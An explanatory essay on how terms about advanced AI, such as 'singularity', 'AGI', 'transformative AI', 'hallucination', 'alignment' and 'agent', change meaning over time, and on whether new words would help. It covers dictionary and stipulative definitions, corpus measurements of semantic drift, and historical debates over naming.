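# How technical terms about advanced AI change meaning, and whether new words help

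## The words in dispute and what it means for a term to drift

Writing about the arrival of very capable artificial intelligence (AI) relies on a few terms, mainly "singularity", "takeoff", "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), "transformative AI" and "superintelligence". Researchers, novelists, companies and officials often use these terms to mean different things, and some of the people who introduced them later had to correct misunderstandings of what they meant.

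"AGI" is a simple example. In 2023, researchers at Microsoft tested GPT-4, a language model built by OpenAI, and concluded that it "could reasonably be viewed as an early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI (quoted in Nguyen 2026, *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*). *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article on the US Marine Corps University website, treats AGI as another name for superintelligence, which it defines as an artificial intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive abilities of humans" in every useful field. Suppose one person learned the word from the Microsoft researchers and another from the Marine Corps article. If asked whether AGI had begun to appear by 2023, the first would say yes and the second no, though they may agree about every test that GPT-4 passed or failed.

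Misunderstandings like this raise the questions of how technical terms change meaning and whether new terms would help. Answering them requires a few distinctions from linguistics and the philosophy of language, because people who complain that a word has changed may be complaining about different things.

### Reference, definition and dispute

A word's reference is what it picks out in the world, and its connotation is what else it suggests about the subject or the person using it. In January 1983 the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted in the magazine *Omni* that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach "a kind of singularity". The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry also quotes a 1994 issue of *Science Fiction Eye*, in which a writer describes excited talk about the "Singularity"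 as the symptom of an illness. Both writers refer to the same supposed event, but by 1994 the word also suggested that the person using it was a little ridiculous.

A dictionary definition reports how people use a word, and it can be wrong about that. A stipulative definition sets how an author will use a word, so it cannot be false, though readers may find it unhelpful or ignore it. An operational definition states the measurement or test by which to apply the word. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, tried both a stipulative and an operational definition of "transformative AI", a term used by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. The short version is a stipulation: AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The longer version lists more specific conditions, one of which comes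 close to a test that an economist could at least try to check. It requires AI systems that can do, unaided and at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages. Karnofsky warned that the longer version was still "far from precise" and that neither version strictly implied the other. A system might pass the test without changing the world very much, or change the world without passing the test, which is a common problem with operational definitions.

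A dispute is verbal if it exists only, or partly, because the parties use a word differently. The disagreement over whether GPT-4 was an early AGI is verbal if the two speakers have the same beliefs about GPT-4. A substantive dispute would continue even if the parties agreed on what the words meant. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky have had a substantive dispute about how AI would move past the human level, because they predict different things. According to AISafety.info, an introductory website about AI safety, both expect very fast change eventually, but Yudkowsky argues for a sudden jump driven by one system improving itself, and Hanson for a more gradual process spread over many places.

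People can also agree about the facts but disagree about the word. Orban's *Remembering Vernor Vinge* reproduces a 2008 interview in which Vinge recalled using "singularity" on a conference panel in 1982. The roboticist Hans Moravec agreed with everything Vinge had said there except the choice of that term.

Most real disputes are partly about words and partly about facts. Nguyen contrasts the Microsoft verdict on GPT-4 with AI researcher Yann LeCun's remark that current systems are not even as smart as a household cat, and traces the clash to different meanings of "intelligence". The Microsoft researchers meant the breadth of the model's performance, while LeCun meant planning, reasoning and an understanding of the world. Nguyen suggests that separate words for these facets would make such debates more precise. They probably would, but whether a given model can plan is a factual question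 that would remain even if everyone agreed on the vocabulary. Nguyen also accepts that clarifying concepts cannot by itself establish whether AI systems reason.

### What counts as drift

Drift is a gradual change in what a word refers to or suggests, without anyone announcing a new definition. The meaning of "singularity" has changed both by drift and by announcement. In the 1950s the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about ever faster technological progress, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quoted Ulam but openly departed from von Neumann, who appeared to be thinking of normal progress, by treating the creation of superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity. This change was a stipulation rather than drift, because a reader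 can find the sentence where Vinge makes it.

Vinge (1998), in *Singularity*, observed that discussions of the idea had "more often than not spread out to things quite different". He again reduced it to two claims: that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and that once it existed, progress would become harder to understand in a way that past advances were not. This restatement did not fix the word's meaning. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction now defines the singularity as the point at which technological innovation radically transforms society, "esp." the point at which AI outpaces human intelligence. What Vinge called the essence is therefore the dictionary's main example of something broader, and that broader sense is closer to von Neumann's than to Vinge's.

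"Intelligence" has drifted in a different way. According to Nguyen, early AI researchers had no shared definition and worked instead with particular abilities, such as problem-solving or the use of language. As machines succeeded at tasks that had once seemed hard, researchers' sense of what counted as intelligence shifted. The tests for intelligence changed, though its dictionary definition could have stayed the same.

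### A chronology of the vocabulary

Most of the years below are the publication years of the texts that writers usually cite. The year for "takeoff" is that of an early use, which may not be the first. The year for the revival of "AGI" is roughly when the editors of a book chose the name, some time before the book came out.

| Year | Term | Gloss |
|---|---|---|
| 1955 | Artificial intelligence | The attempt to make machines simulate learning and every other feature of intelligence |
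| 1965 | Intelligence explosion | A chain of improvement in which machines cleverer than people design still cleverer ones |
| 1993 | Singularity | The point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes existing models of the future useless |
| 1997 | Artificial general intelligence | AI that rivals or surpasses the human brain and can stand in for it in nearly any industrial or military task |
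| 1998 | Hard and soft takeoff | A passage through the singularity that takes months or hours (hard), or years or decades (soft) |
| About 2002 | AGI, revived | A name for AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond |
| 2016 | Transformative AI | AI whose effects match or exceed those of the agricultural or industrial revolution |

Many accounts, including Nguyen's, date "artificial intelligence" to 1956, the year of the Dartmouth College summer workshop from which the field takes its beginning. But the term already appears in the title of *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955). The typescript is dated 31 August 1955, and the encyclopedia article *Dartmouth workshop* puts the formal submission two days later. The proposal rested on the conjecture that people could describe "every aspect of learning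 or any other feature of intelligence" precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. It did not define intelligence, an omission that Nguyen attributes to the practical aim of raising money. John McCarthy chose the name over alternatives such as "automata studies" and "complex information processing", partly to avoid having either to accept Norbert Wiener, the founder of the neighbouring field of cybernetics, as a guru or to argue with him.

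The statistician I. J. Good published the term "intelligence explosion" in 1965, but the wording is a little older. flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces a note in which Good traces the paper to talks in October 1962 and January 1963, a first draft in April 1963 and a slightly amended version in May 1964. In the paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good begins by claiming that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, which he defines as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. He argues that because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines, leading to an intelligence explosion. According to the timeline in Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), Good made much the same argument in 1959, using the word "explosion" on its own.

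The usual citation for "singularity" is Vinge's 1993 essay, written for a symposium sponsored by NASA. His *Omni* piece appeared ten years earlier, and he lists it in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* as "My first in-print fling at the Singularity". The 1993 essay is the fuller statement, so it is a good source for the term's meaning but not for its date.

The term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) was coined twice, independently. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, an abstract for a 1997 conference, Mark Gubrud warned that molecular manufacturing and "artificial general intelligence" had implications far beyond the Pentagon's plans for future war. The phrase did not catch on. Ben Goertzel recounts in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin, both AI researchers, were editing a book provisionally titled "Real AI", which he thought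 too controversial. He emailed friends for a better title, and Shane Legg, a former employee, proposed "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

The terms "hard takeoff" and "soft takeoff" appear in an email debate. According to *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998), Hanson invited 34 people to comment on the idea, 13 did, and an open discussion followed on a mailing list in September 1998. Vinge's contribution sorted the possible futures into no singularity, a hard takeoff and a soft takeoff. He defined neither kind of takeoff, as if readers would already understand the terms, so they may well be older. The durations in the table come from a later interview with Vinge, Roland Berger's *Should we fear AI and singularity?*.

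Karnofsky's post of 6 May 2016 on "transformative AI" compares the term with its rivals, including "superintelligence", which Vinge had used in passing in 1993. Karnofsky quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in nearly every field that matters. The Marine Corps article applies nearly the same definition to AGI as well.

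### Three kinds of trouble

Goertzel's reasons for not using the older name "strong AI" illustrate different ways a term can fail. One is having several meanings. The inventor Ray Kurzweil was using "strong AI" for roughly what Goertzel wanted to name, but philosophers already used it for the claim that a suitably programmed computer would really have a mind, a thesis John Searle had named in order to attack it. A sentence about "strong AI" might therefore concern what a machine can do or whether it has a mind, and a reader who picks the wrong sense will misjudge the sentence.

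Goertzel's other complaint was about unwelcome associations. The opposite of "strong AI" is "weak AI", and calling existing systems weak seemed needlessly insulting to the people who had built them. The chess computer Deep Blue, for one, was a rather strong player. This problem is separate from ambiguity, because people could know exactly which systems "weak AI" covered and still dislike the term.

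A word can also lack a clear boundary even when it has one meaning and no unwelcome associations. Goertzel admitted that "AGI" has this problem, since no real system will ever be totally general and some are only more general than others. The term doesn't specify how general a system must be to qualify. "Takeoff" has a similar problem with when it starts and ends. The outline of Vinge's *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* describes a soft takeoff as a transition lasting years, in which the exact beginning and end might be "a matter of debate". Two observers could share Vinge's definition and all the same data and still disagree about whether a soft takeoff had started.

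These problems need different remedies. If a word has several meanings, using separate words may be enough, as Nguyen proposes for "intelligence". If it has no clear boundary, someone has to set one, as Karnofsky did with a threshold of half of the world's wages, but the word itself can stay the same. Unwelcome associations are the most obvious reason to look for a new word, because a sharper definition doesn't make a word less insulting.

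"AGI" fitted this pattern when Goertzel adopted it. The term avoided the clash with Searle and did not slight the builders of chess computers, but "general" and "intelligence" were still vague. Goertzel noted that Legg and a co-author had collected more than 70 definitions of intelligence. By the time Microsoft's researchers were writing about GPT-4, "AGI" had acquired several meanings too.

The meaning of "transformative AI" drifted in the same way, but faster. Karnofsky intended it as a more inclusive term, so that AI could count as transformative while lacking many human abilities, and it was more inclusive. But by November 2019, three and a half years after his post, *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* (2019) called the term poorly defined and often ambiguous. Some writers meant a change on the scale of electricity or the internal combustion engine, while others meant something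 far more drastic. Open Philanthropy itself published a note explaining how extreme a change it had in mind, and how this might differ from what other people legitimately called a transformative technology. "Transformative" was already an ordinary adjective, and people still used it in its ordinary sense.

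## How a technical term changes meaning

Like "transformative AI", most technical terms start with a handicap, because people who need a name for something new usually choose an existing word. People who never read the definition then pick up the term and apply it to more and more things. It may come to sound better or worse than it once did, and eventually some of its users may benefit from one of its meanings. Not every term goes through all of these changes, or in this order.

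### Borrowing and spread

When a field borrows an ordinary word, it often uses the word as a metaphor. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (2026), a critique of a standard test for software that detects changes in meaning, gives the example of "grasp", which meant holding something before it meant understanding something. In a technical field, the word's older meaning can suggest claims that nobody has argued for. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, call such terms suggestive definitions. Machine learning researchers have named techniques "curiosity" and "fear", and a task "reading comprehension". Lipton and Steinhardt cite a study of one dataset for that task, in which a single sentence was enough to answer 73% of the questions. They add that once a suggestive name has caught on, later authors will confuse readers whether they keep it or replace it.

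Borrowing a word from another technical field causes a different problem, because the word already has an exact meaning. Deconvolution means reversing a mathematical operation called convolution. Deep learning researchers first used the word in that sense, then extended it to networks that perform a different operation, so readers of a new paper can't be sure which operation it refers to. Lipton and Steinhardt call this overloading. They also give the example of "generative model", which traditionally meant a model of the probability distribution of the data. Researchers now apply the term to almost any model that produces realistic-looking output. A reader who knows the older definition would expect such a model to be able to work out the likely values of one part of the data from another, but some can't.

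*Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) quotes Rainer Rehak's observation that AI specialists can use problematic terms among themselves without harm, but that the terms lose their context and limitations when they pass into other fields. Linguists have also established that a word becomes more frequent as its meaning expands, according to *Frequency patterns of semantic change* (2017). This doesn't show that wider use causes the expansion, since a word with more meanings also has more occasions for use.

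### Broadening, loss of content and suitcase words

A word broadens when it comes to cover new things as well as everything it covered before. "Moon" once referred mainly to the Earth's satellite and now covers the satellites of other planets. Narrowing is the reverse. *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications* (Baes, Haslam and Vylomova, 2024) gives the example of "meat", whose Old English ancestor meant any food. Linguists speak of bleaching when a word loses part of its content. "Awesome" once described something that could inspire awe, and now expresses little more than approval. Broadening and bleaching often occur together, because a word with a less specific meaning applies to more things, but "moon" broadened and still has a fairly precise meaning.

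Concept creep is a special case of broadening that affects concepts of harm. In *Concept Creep* (2016), the psychologist Nick Haslam argued that psychology's concepts of abuse, bullying, trauma and prejudice, among others, had expanded horizontally, to cover new kinds of harm, and vertically, to cover milder ones. Baes and colleagues review later studies of psychology texts, which found horizontal creep for addiction, bullying and trauma, but mixed results for vertical creep. Concept creep also differs from ordinary broadening in its proposed causes. People may have become more sensitive to harm, serious harm may have become rarer, or campaigners may have widened the concepts on purpose. "Transformative AI" also drifted towards milder changes, but it does not name a harm, and none of those causes is needed to explain its drift.

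*Consciousness Is a Big Suitcase* (Minsky, 1998) describes "suitcase words", which seem to have one meaning but have several. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, thought that "consciousness" covered perhaps 40 or 50 different mechanisms, and that "memory" and "learning" were similar jumbles. People who use a suitcase word tend to treat everything it covers as a single thing and then look for its essence. A broad word like "moon" does have one meaning, since all moons are natural satellites, but the things a suitcase word covers may have little in common except the name.

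Lipton and Steinhardt found suitcase words in machine learning too. "Generalization" can mean that a model does well on new examples of the kind it trained on, or that it does well in quite different conditions, and people who confuse the two overestimate what the model can do. Lipton and Steinhardt still accept suitcase words where no technical argument depends on them. They think "artificial intelligence" may be a good name for a university department, for example.

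### When a word starts to sound better or worse

Pejoration is drift in which a word's connotations become worse, as with "silly", which once meant helpless or deserving of sympathy. Amelioration is the opposite, as with "knight", which once meant a boy or servant. What the word refers to can change at the same time, as when "boor" went from meaning a peasant to meaning a person with bad manners. But connotations can also change while the reference stays the same, as they did when "singularity" was mocked early on.

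In extreme cases a word becomes loaded language, which marks its user as a member of a group and discourages further thought. Replacing the word may not help, because the new one may just pick up the same connotations. The psychologist Steven Pinker calls this process the euphemism treadmill.

### Strategic polysemy and "glosslighting"

A word is polysemous when it has several related meanings. Polysemy is usually harmless. "Newspaper", for example, can mean the copy lying on the table or the company that hired a new editor, and no one is misled or gains anything from the double meaning. LaCroix and colleagues call this innocent polysemy. Polysemy becomes strategic when the speaker benefits from more than one meaning at once, as in a pun or an advertisement that one group of customers will read differently from everyone else.

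LaCroix and colleagues focus on a kind of strategic polysemy they call glosslighting, a blend of "glossary" and "gaslight". A person glosslights by using a technically redefined word in a way that evokes its familiar meaning, while still being able to deny that meaning by citing the technical definition. A pun doesn't qualify, because the punster has no technical definition to cite.

The paper is not quite consistent about intent. It first defines strategic polysemy as something a speaker intends, but elsewhere it includes ambiguity whose effects are merely foreseeable, and says that "strategic" does not require a conscious intention to deceive. Its argument depends on the broader definition. Suppose a researcher uses "reasoning" in a narrow sense in a paper, a press officer repeats the word, a journalist takes it literally and an investor is impressed. Everyone involved may be sincere, but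 the ambiguity still produces a benefit, which gives people a reason to keep using the word. LaCroix and colleagues require only that the misunderstanding was foreseeable and that institutions reward it.

LaCroix and colleagues' first case is "hallucination". In ordinary and clinical use, someone who hallucinates is, roughly, seeming to perceive something without a stimulus. A language model has no senses, and when it invents a citation it is only producing a likely sequence of words. They argue that the word suggests a mind, and that researchers can drop this suggestion whenever it becomes inconvenient by calling the same event a statistical error.

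The word's history complicates this. LaCroix and colleagues found several independent uses that predate the 2015 blog post by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, to which popular accounts trace the word. In 1982 a technical report on automatic summarising used "hallucinations" for complete misreadings of a text that a program produced without any sign that they were wrong. Its author thought it would probably be better for the program to produce nothing. In image processing, by contrast, a hallucination was useful. A 1985 thesis on fingerprints used the word for an intermediate step, and researchers later "hallucinated" faces as a final output, knowing that the added detail was literally false. So the word had a technical use for machine errors decades before OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. It is also an odd choice for promoting a product because it names a fault, though it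 may still mislead people about what kind of fault it is.

"Alignment" fits the theory better. In policy debates it suggests harmony between AI systems and human values, but in technical work it usually means success on a narrower proxy, such as producing answers that human raters prefer. LaCroix and colleagues argue that this gap lets developers hint at an ethical assurance while committing only to a technique. They also point out that programmers used to call unintended behaviour a bug.

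#### Retreating, or just using a term of the trade?

Nearly every profession gives narrow meanings to ordinary words, and a professional who explains one of them to an outsider is not necessarily backing down. LaCroix and colleagues borrow a distinction from the philosopher Elisabeth Camp between what the people in a conversation believe and the conversational record, meaning what they have officially committed themselves to. Someone who defines a term at the start, and draws only conclusions that follow from the definition, has put the narrow meaning on the record and is not backing down by pointing to it later.

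Readers can test an argument by putting the narrow definition back into the original claim and seeing whether the claim still supports the conclusion. Suppose a researcher counts invented citations and reports that one model hallucinates less than another. Inventing fewer citations is still a good reason to prefer the first model for finding references. Now suppose a company says that its model is aligned and can therefore run a hospital ward unsupervised. If "aligned" means that raters preferred the model's answers, the conclusion doesn't follow. If the company tells critics that it only ever meant "aligned" in this sense, it is retreating to the narrow definition.

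Real cases are less clear-cut. LaCroix and colleagues discuss a well-known paper on chain-of-thought prompting, a technique in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The paper's title states that the technique "elicits reasoning", although the paper itself leaves open whether the model is reasoning. The title's claim is trivial if "reasoning" just means writing the intermediate steps that the prompt asks for, but substantive if it means better scores on tests of reasoning. Whether the caveat is a retreat from the title's claim depends on which of these narrow meanings the paper's argument relies on.

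This check would not fully satisfy LaCroix and colleagues, who hold that scare quotes, footnotes and disclaimers don't excuse a researcher whose words will almost certainly mislead the public. But their objection is to the choice of word, and it could apply to a careful researcher who has argued honestly. Its force also depends on how many readers misunderstand the word. LaCroix and colleagues cite headlines and research on people's tendency to see human traits in nonhuman things, but they don't test how readers understand the words in question.

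LaCroix and colleagues mainly recommend that researchers describe what a system does, especially when speaking to outsiders, and that journalists choose the more precise term where there is one. They draw on the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who complained in 1976 about "wishful mnemonics", such as naming part of a program UNDERSTAND. McDermott suggested calling it something like G0034 and seeing whether anyone was still convinced that it understood. LaCroix and colleagues also supply a table of translations as an optional communication aid. In it, "attention" becomes "weighted similarity operations", for example.

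The table also shows how hard it is to replace a metaphor with a literal-sounding phrase, which can be wrong in a way that the metaphor isn't. It translates "hallucination" as "output divergence from training distribution", but the same paper explains that an invented citation is a statistically likely sequence given the training distribution.

### The career of "agent"

"Agent" has gone through most of these changes. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) traces the word from older uses in chemistry, biology and economics to a 1973 paper on a model of computation. The model's basic unit was "an active agent which plays a role on cue according to a script". The term spread through AI research during the 1990s. In their 1995 textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig expected an agent to operate autonomously, perceive its environment, persist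 over time, adapt to change and pursue goals. That year, Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings distinguished a weak notion of agency from a stronger one. The weak notion required autonomy, responsiveness, initiative and the ability to interact with other agents, and the stronger one added human-like properties such as belief and obligation. Wooldridge and Jennings warned that without discussion "agent" might become a "noise term".

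Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, gave "agent" a more settled meaning. In this field, an agent has goals, senses the state of its environment and acts to change it. Researchers first used large language models as components of such systems, for planning or for understanding instructions. Later they used "agent" for the language model itself, or for a pipeline connecting a model to tools and data. By 2024 the AI company Anthropic defined agents as systems in which language models direct their own processes and use of tools, while LangChain, which makes software for building agents, required only that a model decide an application's control flow.

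Bent argues that this variety of meanings does harm. Two papers at the same conference were about "agents", but in one these were language models arranged in a hierarchy to make medical decisions, and in the other they were systems learning to play hide and seek. Benchmarks for agents measure different things because their makers define "agent" differently, which makes results hard to compare or reproduce. Bent also fears that policymakers will adopt obsolete or incomplete definitions. The evidence that definitions differ is strong, but the evidence that this does harm is weaker, particularly on policy. Bent shows that one advocacy group's definition has reached policy writers, but not that it has led to a bad rule.

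The proposed redefinition has two parts. To count as an agent at all, a system must have a measurable and lasting effect on its environment, pursue goals through planning in several steps, and keep a representation of the state of its environment that persists between interactions. Systems that pass can then score at a threshold, intermediate or advanced level on five dimensions:

- how well they interact with their environment
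- how complex their goals are
- how coherently they operate over time
- how far they learn and adapt
- how autonomous they are

A simple chatbot fails the entry test, but a standard robot vacuum cleaner passes it, with intermediate scores for autonomy and coherence over time and low scores for the rest.

Scoring several dimensions is more informative than arguing over a yes or no, but the entry test has problems. Bent excludes old-fashioned expert systems partly because they can't learn, but learning isn't one of the three requirements, and the vacuum cleaner passes even though it can't learn either. The test also excludes purely reactive systems, although a formal vocabulary from 1993 listed stimulus-response behaviour among the general properties of agents. The redefinition would therefore exclude some things that have long been called agents. Bent considers other objections, including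 that a stricter definition might stifle research and that nobody could enforce it. Bent replies to the second that enforcement is unnecessary, because researchers can adopt the framework if they find it useful.

Meanwhile, some people who build these systems were settling on a definition without a framework. Simon Willison, a programmer, had long avoided the word "agent" because everyone seemed to mean something different by it. At an Anthropic conference in May 2025, he heard many talks about agents before one speaker defined them as "models using tools in a loop". Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, then proposed that an agent based on a language model "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". But in October he came across OpenAI's definition, a system that can "do work independently on behalf of the user", which would also cover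 much ordinary software. The word's meaning seems to have narrowed among programmers while staying broad in company announcements.

Willison's definition is close to the translation that LaCroix and colleagues recommend, which is a model in a control loop with memory, tools and a way of choosing tasks. So programmers already use the technical meaning when they say "agent" to each other. LaCroix and colleagues object to descriptions such as Google's, in which agents have reasoning, planning and a level of autonomy. They argue that "agentic" systems are mostly old designs under a new name. They may be right about the design, but a description of the loop doesn't show how much a system can do, which depends largely on the model inside it.

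### Measuring drift

Histories like this one rely on someone choosing the quotations. Linguists can also measure changes in meaning across millions of texts, assuming that the words around a word reflect its meaning. In a simple version, they count the words that appear near a given word in two periods, treat each set of counts as a vector, and use the angle between the vectors to measure the change.

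Suppose that in an early set of texts "agent" appears near "reward" 8 times, near "robot" 6 times and near "chatbot" never. In a later set of the same size the counts are 0, 6 and 8. The vectors are a = (8, 6, 0) and b = (0, 6, 8), and the measure is:

change = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction is 8 × 0 + 6 × 6 + 0 × 8 = 36. Each vector has length √(64 + 36) = 10, so the fraction, known as the cosine similarity, is 36/100 = 0.36, and the change is 0.64. With counts like these, a change of 0 would mean that the mix of neighbours had stayed the same, and a change of 1 would mean that the two periods had no neighbours in common. If the later counts had been 16, 12 and 0, the change would have been 0, because the word would have become twice as common but kept the same mix of neighbours. Modern systems learn vectors with hundreds of numbers instead of counting three words, but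 they compare them in the same way.

In *DHPLT*, Fedorova, Kutuzov and Umarova (2026) present a collection of web pages they built for studying how words change meaning. It covers 41 languages and three periods, 2011–2015, 2020–2021 and 2024 onwards, with a million documents per period for most languages. As a check, they looked up the English words whose vectors were closest to that of "AI". In the first period, these were video-game terms such as "multiplayer" and "NPCs" (computer-controlled characters). In the second they included "chatbots" and "robotics", and in the third "generative", "ChatGPT" and "LLMs" (large language models). Spanish showed a similar progression.

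They also compared individual occurrences of "AI" across periods and averaged the distances, with three other words for comparison:

| Periods compared | AI | remote | legislative | jurisdiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–2015 and 2020–2021 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| 2011–2015 and 2024 onwards | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| 2020–2021 and 2024 onwards | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

Even the stable legal words score above 0.4, because no two sentences use a word in exactly the same way. Only the differences between columns therefore mean much. "AI" changed most, but mainly between the first two periods. From 2020–2021 to 2024, which includes ChatGPT's release, it scored only a little higher than "remote". This may be because the documents are dated by when a crawler downloaded them. A page downloaded in 2024 may be ten years old, which blurs the later periods.

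These numbers don't distinguish a change of meaning from a change of subject. In 2012, people who wrote about "AI" were often discussing computer opponents in games, and in 2024 they were often discussing ChatGPT, but both groups might have accepted the same dictionary definition.

Connotation needs a separate measurement. Fedorova and colleagues had a language model suggest substitutes for "AI" in 100 sentences from each period. The suggestions for 2024 included "censorship" and "scammers". This looks like pejoration, but the shift from optimism to pessimism that they report rests on their own reading of the lists. Baes and colleagues have a more systematic method, which they applied to "mental health" and "mental illness". They take the words within five places of the target and average their pleasantness scores, which American volunteers gave on a scale from 1 to 9. They measure breadth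 separately by applying the cosine formula to pairs of sentences from the same period, and they treat a word as broader the more those sentences differ.

Vectors are also poor at detecting disagreements about a term's boundaries. People who think GPT-4 was an early AGI and people who think it was nowhere near AGI will both use the word close to "GPT-4", "human-level" and "benchmark". The two groups' vectors for "AGI" could be almost identical even though they apply the word to different things. To find such disagreements, someone has to read the texts and work out what each writer meant.

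*Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) examines how researchers use the term "alignment". The study used keywords, clustering and human readers to select 281 papers about aligning AI with social expectations from about 37,000 papers on language technology from 2022 to 2025. Readers then used each title and abstract to label what the researchers wanted to align, and could give a paper more than one label. The most common label was "underspecified", given to 69 papers, or about a quarter, followed by safety with 62.

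Some of those 69 papers may well state their target after the abstract. But Dönmez and Falenska found similar vagueness when they read part of the collection more closely, including all the papers in the groups on values, morals and culture. Depending on the paper, "values" could mean written principles, signals in data about which answers people preferred, or directions in a model's internal activity.

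## How "singularity" acquired religious and cult-like connotations

Vinge took "singularity" from mathematics and physics, where it had an exact meaning. Some readers who knew that meaning complained that the new one did not match it. Others objected instead that the word made its users sound like religious believers.

### What the metaphor kept

A function has a singularity where it is undefined or stops being smooth. The usual example is 1/x at x = 0. As x shrinks from 0.1 to 0.01 to 0.001, 1/x grows from 10 to 100 to 1,000, and it keeps growing without limit as x approaches 0. At 0 it has no value, because division by zero is undefined. Physicists use the word for the centre of a black hole, where their theory gives an infinite density and no longer makes useful predictions.

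In the 1983 *Omni* piece, which the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes, Vinge compared the coming change to the "knotted space-time" inside a black hole because it would be just as impenetrable. Ten years later, he described a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". His metaphor kept the acceleration and the failure of prediction but dropped the infinity. He wrote of "an exponential runaway", but exponential growth remains finite at any given time.

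The writer Kevin Kelly objected to the argument of Ray Kurzweil, who had made the word "singularity" famous with his charts of exponential progress. In The Technium, an online book in progress, Kelly argued that anything growing exponentially always seems to shoot up to infinity "just about now", whenever "now" is. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, agreed that the curve is smooth and that the singularity is not a discrete event. But smooth growth can still have sudden effects. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, doubled from 10,000 nodes to 20,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. A doubling from 10 million nodes mattered far more, though it looks identical on a graph.

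Kurzweil added that the metaphor referred to a black hole's event horizon, the boundary that hides what is inside, and had never been about infinity. This answers Kelly's objection, but by his account "singularity" is the wrong word, since it names a different part of a black hole.

### Templeton's search for a better word

Brad Templeton, an internet entrepreneur who had published one of Vinge's novels in hypertext, argued in *We need a better word than "Singularity"* (2004) that the term was inaccurate to anyone who knew the mathematics and meant nothing to anyone else. His example of an earlier singularity was language. He argued that our ancestors before speech could not have understood the beauty of poetry, however long someone spent explaining it, yet the change was continuous, with no identifiable second when language capable of Shakespeare arose. Templeton wanted a word that suggested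 a blind corner, which people can't see around until they reach it. He admitted that a corner doesn't convey acceleration and that flying off a cliff would convey it better.

His readers suggested many alternatives. Brian Hurt liked "technological phase change", because water follows rules that nobody could work out from how ice behaves, and because part of a block of ice can melt while the rest stays frozen. Damien Broderick considered "the Curtain" and "the Wall", which also don't convey acceleration, and then offered "the Spike", the title of his book. Other readers proposed "tipping point", "the point of anthesis" (the opening of a flower), "the Emergence" and, in 2009, "defining moment".

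Brian Atkins, who had helped found the Singularity Institute with Yudkowsky, defended the word "singularity". If a machine improved itself fast enough, Atkins wrote, people could later pick out a "period of 75.8 hours in 2018 when things changed", which would come very close to the mathematical meaning. Vinge had also been speaking of a specific event, the creation of a greater-than-human intelligence. Atkins thought Templeton really wanted a name for a "slow Singularity", which might never happen and was not what Vinge meant.

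Atkins was right that a name can presuppose a forecast. Someone who expects the change to take 75.8 hours has little reason to use a word that suggests a long, gradual change. But even a change that fast would not happen at a single point in time, and nothing in the scenario has to become infinite.

Another reader, Steve, made a simpler defence in 2006, arguing that the word was already established and that people who had never heard of 1/x could learn it like any other label. Steve also liked the sound of "The Singularity", with its capital letter and definite article. Templeton replied that there had been a few singularities before and might be more, so he would not capitalise the word.

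By 2008, Kurzweil had used "singularity" in the title of a popular book, against Templeton's advice, and people had become more attached to the word. Four years after his first post, Templeton (2008) proposed his own replacement, "the Takeoff", in *Better word than "singularity"*. He argued that everyone knows what a takeoff is, that nobody would confuse an aircraft's takeoff with a technological upheaval, and that the image combines sudden acceleration with departure into a new realm. People who studied the subject already spoke of hard and soft takeoffs. Templeton knew that "takeoff" also had a negative sense, similar to "rip-off", but did not expect this to matter much. He rejected "the Spike" because a spike comes down again.

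One reader loved the name, but another, mendel, found it bland and asked what was wrong with "paradigm shift". Templeton answered that marketers had reduced that phrase to mean "A minor new release of our product". He conceded that "takeoff" might be too mild as well, and considered "the Upheave", though it suggested vomiting. He thought the best coined terms are brand new but still suggest what they mean.

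Andreas Ehn, a third reader, argued that the mathematical word might be accurate after all. Suppose that computers double in speed every two years, and that machines as clever as human engineers take over the work of designing them. The next doubling takes two years. The machines then think twice as fast, so the one after that takes a year, and the following ones take six months, three months and so on. The total time for all the doublings is:

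2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

An infinite number of doublings would fit into four years. If t is the number of years since the machines took over, their speed at each doubling is 4/(4 − t), which is 1 at the start, 2 after two years, 4 after three and 8 after three and a half. This is the 1/x curve again, with the time remaining in place of x. Ehn pointed out that the argument assumes no physical limits to computation, "a big assumption". It also assumes that design speeds up in exact proportion to the computers, with no delays for manufacturing or experiments.

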